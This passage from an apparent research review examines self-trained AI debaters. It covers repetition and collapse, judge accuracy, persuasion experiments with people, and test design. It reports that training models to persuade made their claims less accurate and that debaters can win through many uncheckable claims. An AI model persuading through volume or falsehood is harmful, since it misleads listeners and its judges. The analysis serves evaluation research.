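Li, He and colleagues changed how the method measures repetition. A language model translates each question into a short program that solves it, which removes story details such as chickens and cars. A second model turns the program into a vector, so that questions with similar solutions get similar vectors. The question writer loses reward if a new question is too close to any one past question, or too close to past questions on average. Old questions make up about 30% of the solver's training set, to prevent forgetting. The score rose in all five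 rounds and reached 52.6%. It reached 49.6% without the penalty based on past questions, and 50.5% without comparison by solution method.

Speeches can have the same problem. "Fewer cars would mean cleaner air" and "exhaust fumes damage children's lungs" share almost no words, but both support a car ban on grounds of pollution. An argument about bus capacity would add more variety than a third argument about pollution. Li, He and colleagues warn that their method may not work where reasoning is hard to express as code, as it is in most debates.

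### Habits that two players share

In self-play, both sides come from the same model and can acquire the same habits. If every sampled reply begins by accusing the opponent of misinterpretation, best-of-N can't select one that doesn't. The habit gives neither side an advantage, but they also never face an opponent against whom it would be a disadvantage.

A player with no real choices left can lose much more to an opponent that keeps adapting than to a fixed one. Kujur (2026), in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, found this in card games, using small game-playing programs rather than language models. Halfway through training in Kuhn poker, he removed one player's option to bet, which left it with no real choices. It lost an average of 0.228 chips per game against a fixed, well-trained opponent, but 0.926 against one that kept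 learning. When he left the player one real choice, it lost only 0.065, even in self-play.

The study shows that a learning opponent can turn a limited weakness into near-certain defeat. It doesn't show that self-play would make a debater inflexible, because the rules imposed the restriction. An opponent that learns to expose a debater's habits should normally help the debater, but only if the debater can still argue in other ways.

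### A loop in a published debate

None of the studies of collapse and repetition above trained debaters, but a debate published by Arnesen and colleagues contains visibly degraded text. In its reply for the missionary side of the debate about the travelling family, the fully trained model quotes "It's not big, but" and then repeats those words dozens of times. If the researchers counted such repetitions as quotations, they could also account for some of the 96% rise in quoted words.

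One transcript can't show how often this happened or whether self-training caused it. Shumailov and colleagues point out that many kinds of language models fall into loops. However, looping text still appeared after two iterations, despite the KL constraint, the restart from the supervised model and the accumulated data.

Penalising repetition isn't a reliable fix either. When Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases, their models used less suitable words instead, and perplexity doubled. For debate, discarding looping speeches before fine-tuning would be safer than forcing the model to finish them in different words.

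### Remedies and their costs

The example of quoting and storytelling gives a rough comparison of four approaches. In all four, quoting makes up 60% of the starting speeches, and it also makes up 60% of the human debates. Quoting wins 55% of its debates and storytelling wins 45%. The set of starting speeches is as large as each round's set of winners.

| Approach | Quoting after ten rounds | Main cost |
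|---|---|---|
| Train on the latest winners only | 92% | Storytelling nearly disappears |
| Make human debates a fifth of every training set | 74% | People have to produce the debates |
| Keep the starting speeches and all earlier winners | 69% | The last training set is 11 times as large as the first round's winners |
| Add a KL penalty with a fixed reference and β = 0.5 | At most 65% | The penalty also holds back useful changes |

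The **KL penalty** limits how far the mix can move. If a developer maximises the win rate minus β times the KL divergence, the odds of quoting at the optimum are 1.5 × e^(0.10/β), where 0.10 is the difference in win rates. That gives a quoting probability of 65% for β = 0.5 and 92% for β = 0.05. This limit holds only if the reference model stays fixed. If the developer replaces it with the latest model after every round, then with β = 0.5 the odds can grow by a factor of 1.22 each round, as they did without a penalty.

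Restarting from the supervised model keeps changes from earlier rounds out of the starting weights, but it doesn't fix the training data. If the last debater wrote only quotation-heavy speeches, a fresh copy trained on them will learn the same style. Keeping older speeches in the training set slows this narrowing, although in the example the share of quoting still rises slowly after the tenth round. It also slows the spread of good new arguments and preserves errors in the old speeches.

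Including human debates in the training data limits narrowing more reliably. In the example, quoting levels off just under 75% if a fifth of the data always comes from people. Shumailov and colleagues' result with 10% original text also suggests that a modest share can help, though *Strong Model Collapse* gives reason to doubt that it solves the problem completely. Reusing old debates is cheap, but they cover a limited set of questions and reflect the habits of a few debaters. New debates require skilled people, and a strong model may eventually learn less from their speeches than from its own.

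Keeping several winners per question weakens selection. The best speech out of eight is at quantile 0.89 on average, with a KL divergence of 1.2 nats. Keeping the best four lowers the average quantile to 0.72 and the divergence to about 0.4 nats, but all four could still make the same argument. A developer who wants variety could instead keep the best speech for each distinct reason, much as the evolving debate prompts competed only within their own style. Some of these speeches would be weaker than the ones they replaced.

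To measure novelty in reasons instead of wording, a language model could summarize each speech's main claims and the evidence for them, then compare the summaries with those from earlier rounds. This adds a model call for every speech, and the summaries may miss important differences. Some questions also have one decisive piece of evidence, and rewarding novelty could wrongly penalize a debater for citing it every time. Repetition penalties in mathematics don't fully reveal this risk. Using the novelty measurement only to choose among speeches with similar scores would reduce it.

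Older opponents can keep old challenges in training, but they don't make the learner write in its old styles. For example, a pool may still include an opponent that argues through stories long after the learner has stopped doing so. In Kujur's poker experiment, a pool of five opponent strategies reduced the restricted player's loss from 0.927 to 0.418. He writes that larger pools helped more, but the reported losses rose from 0.275 with three strategies to 0.598 with fifteen. The five-strategy result comes from only three runs and is no reason to assume that adding checkpoints always helps.

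## Do human judges find the trained arguments better?

Most of the win rates so far come from model judges, so they measure what persuades a model. Wang and colleagues found that human ratings of their debaters rose with training, but much of the improvement came from imitating GPT-4o. The larger studies with people have tested general-purpose models, sometimes selecting the most persuasive of several outputs. They offer indirect evidence about self-training and none about opponent pools.

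### Four questions for a listener

A researcher can ask judges which side won, whether their view has moved, which answer is correct, or how good each argument was. Suppose a resident who opposes banning cars from her city centre reads a debate about it. She might decide that the side for the ban won, because it answered every objection, and still oppose the ban. She might also believe that side's false claim that the ban would halve pollution, and then do worse on a factual question about pollution than she would have before reading the debate. She might also rate the losing side's evidence higher.

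Asking judges who won comes closest to the reward that debaters train on. Asking them for their own views measures persuasion, which a campaign would value whether or not its claims were true. Asking them which answer is correct measures their accuracy. Ratings can separate logic from presentation, though a judge who enjoyed a speech may rate it higher on every criterion.

### Selected arguments and human accuracy

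The 2024 paper *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports how often human judges picked the correct answer to questions about stories they couldn't read. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive without changing their weights. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy, which like the judges couldn't read the story, picked the version it rated most persuasive. Each debater wrote three arguments of up to 150 words. A consultant, who argued alone, could write 300 words at a time, so the judge had the same amount to read in both formats.

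| What the judge had | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People who can read the stories get about 89% of such questions right, so debate brought the human judges close to that level. However, these judges were a careful group, because the researchers kept only the 21 of 30 recruits who agreed best with the others and explained their decisions well.

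Model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The researchers report that human judges also became more accurate with more persuasive debaters. This supports the selection step of expert iteration, because the arguments a model selected also helped people. But the experiment involved no training, so it can't show whether people would still benefit after several rounds of training.

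### Correcting mistaken beliefs

People judging a story they haven't read have little reason to favour either answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead tested people who already held a view, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accepted at NeurIPS. The researchers wrote pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. Anyone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will find the false statement more plausible, and about half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief of this kind.

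In the main condition, 92 people each chose a statement, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The number who chose correctly rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%). Nineteen people switched to the correct answer and four switched away from it. If those 23 people had switched at random, only 13 or 14 would have ended up right, which is still more than half because more people started out wrong.

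The increase in accuracy is more impressive than the final result of 53 correct answers, which is within the range of chance. Guessing would produce 46 on average. Among people who started with the mistaken general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, but most of them still chose the false statement.

Consultancy didn't improve accuracy, which went from 51% to 49% among 80 people who questioned a single consultant. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than in the debate condition, where it rose from 58 to 68. Comparing the two methods by confidence alone would therefore have favored consultancy.

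Carro and colleagues also grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and combined their verdicts. When votes were weighted in proportion to confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate in a chat room produced no further gain beyond that from reading it.

Model judges read the same debates. The table compares the human result with the accuracy of model judges whose prompts assigned them no prior belief.

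| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. When prompts gave the judges true or false general beliefs, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve.

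Most of the models were far more accurate than people even after the debate, so these results don't show that people are better judges. The models' training data probably included many of the facts, so a debate gave them less new information. The researchers also wrote the statements, and no expert in the subjects checked them.

### What this means for training with a model judge

If Claude Sonnet 4 judged the debates used to train a debater on questions like these, it would be right about 85% of the time before reading the debate and 79% afterwards. The debates would add errors to the reward, and further training could reinforce whatever misled the judge. The improvement among human judges doesn't reduce this risk, because the debater would never train on their verdicts.

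Kenton and colleagues' solver did improve under a weaker model judge, but on mathematics problems, where a judge can check some of the reasoning. Whether debate helps a model judge therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model. When developers test a judge on questions with known answers, they should record its answer before and after each debate to check that the debates help. Fine-tuning the judge on human verdicts, as Arnesen and colleagues did, could bring it closer to human readers, but it would also teach the judge human mistakes.

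### A model against experienced debaters

When a motion has no correct answer, researchers can ask people to judge which side won. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 Oxford-style debates, in which one side proposes a motion and the other opposes it. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, faced 20 experienced human debaters in written debates of six turns. Five people rated each anonymised debate, choosing a winner and scoring both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

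The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most measures of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing it was. Training it further on overall verdicts might therefore improve its presentation without improving the substance of its arguments.

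The raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they judged the winner, whether that side was the model or a person. This could mean that winning arguments persuade people, or that people pick as the winner whichever side persuaded them.

### Persuading one person at a time

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured changes of view on a much larger scale, in 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 listeners. Listeners rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a persuader, without knowing whether the persuader was a person or a model. The persuader had no opponent, so the format was closer to consultancy than to debate.

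The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for cash prizes. The table shows how much each group changed listeners' views, in points, compared with a chat about an unrelated subject.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | Lead of the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
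| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. It didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

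In another experiment, listeners could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the advantage seems to come from the amount of text. The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

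That explanation may be incomplete. Coaching raised the number of claims debaters made by 54%, but that was only 1.6 more per conversation, so coached debaters made about five. The restricted models made more than twice as many and were no more persuasive. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and listeners' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the models' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

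Both this experiment and the Oxford-style debates used general-purpose models with instructions, and neither tested a debater trained by expert iteration or against an opponent pool. The results show that general-purpose models already argue at an expert level in writing, so a trained debater has to improve on a strong starting point. They also suggest that a trained debater could easily look better by making more claims. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted.

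### Post-training on what moved people

An earlier study comes closer to self-training. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained models to persuade and tested them in conversation with people. Across three experiments, nearly 77,000 participants discussed 707 political issues with 19 models.

The researchers compared two methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion weights. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. In the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, a method called best-of-N.

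Selecting replies increased the average shift by 2.32 percentage points. For the smaller model, selection raised the effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat a version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on the persuasive conversations added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

This result is only limited evidence against expert iteration, because the training conversations came from many different models, whereas expert iteration uses the learner's own outputs, and there was only one round. A conversation's effect also depends on the listener, so some of the 9,000 may have succeeded because the listener was easy to persuade. Fine-tuning the model on the replies that the reward model selected would be a more direct test.

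The same selection method helped commercial models much less, by 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so there is less difference between the options. Selection would also help less with a debater whose speeches had become more alike during training.

Post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%, but where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate. The reward model was trained on changes of view, so nothing in its training favoured true claims over false ones.

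### How to test a trained debater on people

A fair test compares the trained debater with the same model before self-training. One possible design has six steps.

1. Before training starts, set aside motions on topics that don't appear in the training questions.
2. On each motion, have the trained debater and the earlier version debate twice, swapping sides.
3. Hold both to the same length, for example 250 to 300 words per speech, and discard and resample any speech outside that range.
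4. Remove distinctive formatting, label the debaters A and B, and randomise which one appears first.
5. Ask each rater for an opinion on the motion before the debate. Afterwards, ask for the opinion again, then for the winner, and only then for ratings of each speech.
6. Have fact-checkers who don't know which debater is which verify the claims in both sets of speeches.

To test whether the training was worthwhile, a second baseline could have the earlier version write 16 speeches at each turn and use the best, as in the 2024 experiment. If people liked those speeches as much as the trained debater's, training would have saved computation when the model is in use, but it wouldn't have produced better arguments than selection could.

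Even when length is matched, one 300-word speech can make more claims than another, so researchers should also count the claims. They could run a second comparison without a length limit, because users may see the debater's speeches at full length.

The evidence on blinding is mixed. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025), people were more critical of a model's arguments when they knew or suspected that a model was involved. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In this test both debaters are models, so the main thing to hide is which one has had the extra training. Replacing the raters with a model to save money would be unwise, because in *The Thin Line* models' assessments of debates agreed with people's about as often as expected by chance.

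Fact-checking has to be separate from judging who won, since listeners notice few false claims. Suppose the trained debater wins 58% of the time but makes twice as many false claims. The researchers could show the same debates to new raters, with the fact-checkers' notes beside each speech. If the win rate fell to 50%, the advantage would have come from claims that people couldn't check.

This design measures whether people prefer the trained debater. To test whether the trained debater helps them reach the truth, researchers need questions with known answers and two more groups of readers, one for debates between two copies of the trained model and one for debates between two copies of the earlier model.

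### How many debates does a test need?

Suppose the trained debater truly wins 55% of its debates against the earlier version. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from 50%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers need

n = [ (1.96·√(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84·√(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05 ]² ≈ 780

independent debates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 400 debates, a measured win rate of 55% would be just outside the range of noise, but a debater whose true rate is 55% would reach that mark only about half the time. A true win rate of 60% is much easier to detect and takes about 195 debates.

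Five people who read the same debate don't provide five independent results, because a clumsy speech will put them all off. If m people rate each debate, the number of verdicts has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)·ρ,

where ρ measures how strongly verdicts on the same debate agree, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for always. The table assumes that ρ is 0.3.

| Raters per debate | Verdicts needed | Debates needed |
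|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 780 |
| 3 | 1,248 | 416 |
| 5 | 1,716 | 343 |
| 10 | 2,886 | 289 |

A test of a trained debater should give every rater a new debate, since two models can produce one cheaply. Getting several verdicts on each debate makes sense when people write the speeches, because those debates are expensive. If reading a debate and answering the questions takes eight minutes, 780 verdicts take 104 hours. At £12 an hour, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues paid their listeners, that costs about £1,250. With five raters per debate, the test would cost about £2,750.

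Under the same assumption about ρ, the 500 verdicts in the Oxford-style debates carry about as much information as 227 independent ones. The model's true win rate could then be anywhere from about 45% to 58%, so it may have been slightly weaker than its opponents or clearly stronger.

Judgments by the same rater are also not independent, since one rater may always prefer the more formal speaker. Results from debates on the same motion are related too, although swapping sides cancels the advantage of having the easier side. Adding new motions therefore gives more information than holding more debates on the same few.

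Testing whether people reach the correct answer more often takes even more readers, because it compares two groups. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65% requires about 1,470 people in each group. Carro and colleagues could use 92 people because the change they found was over 16 points and each person answered both before and after the debate.
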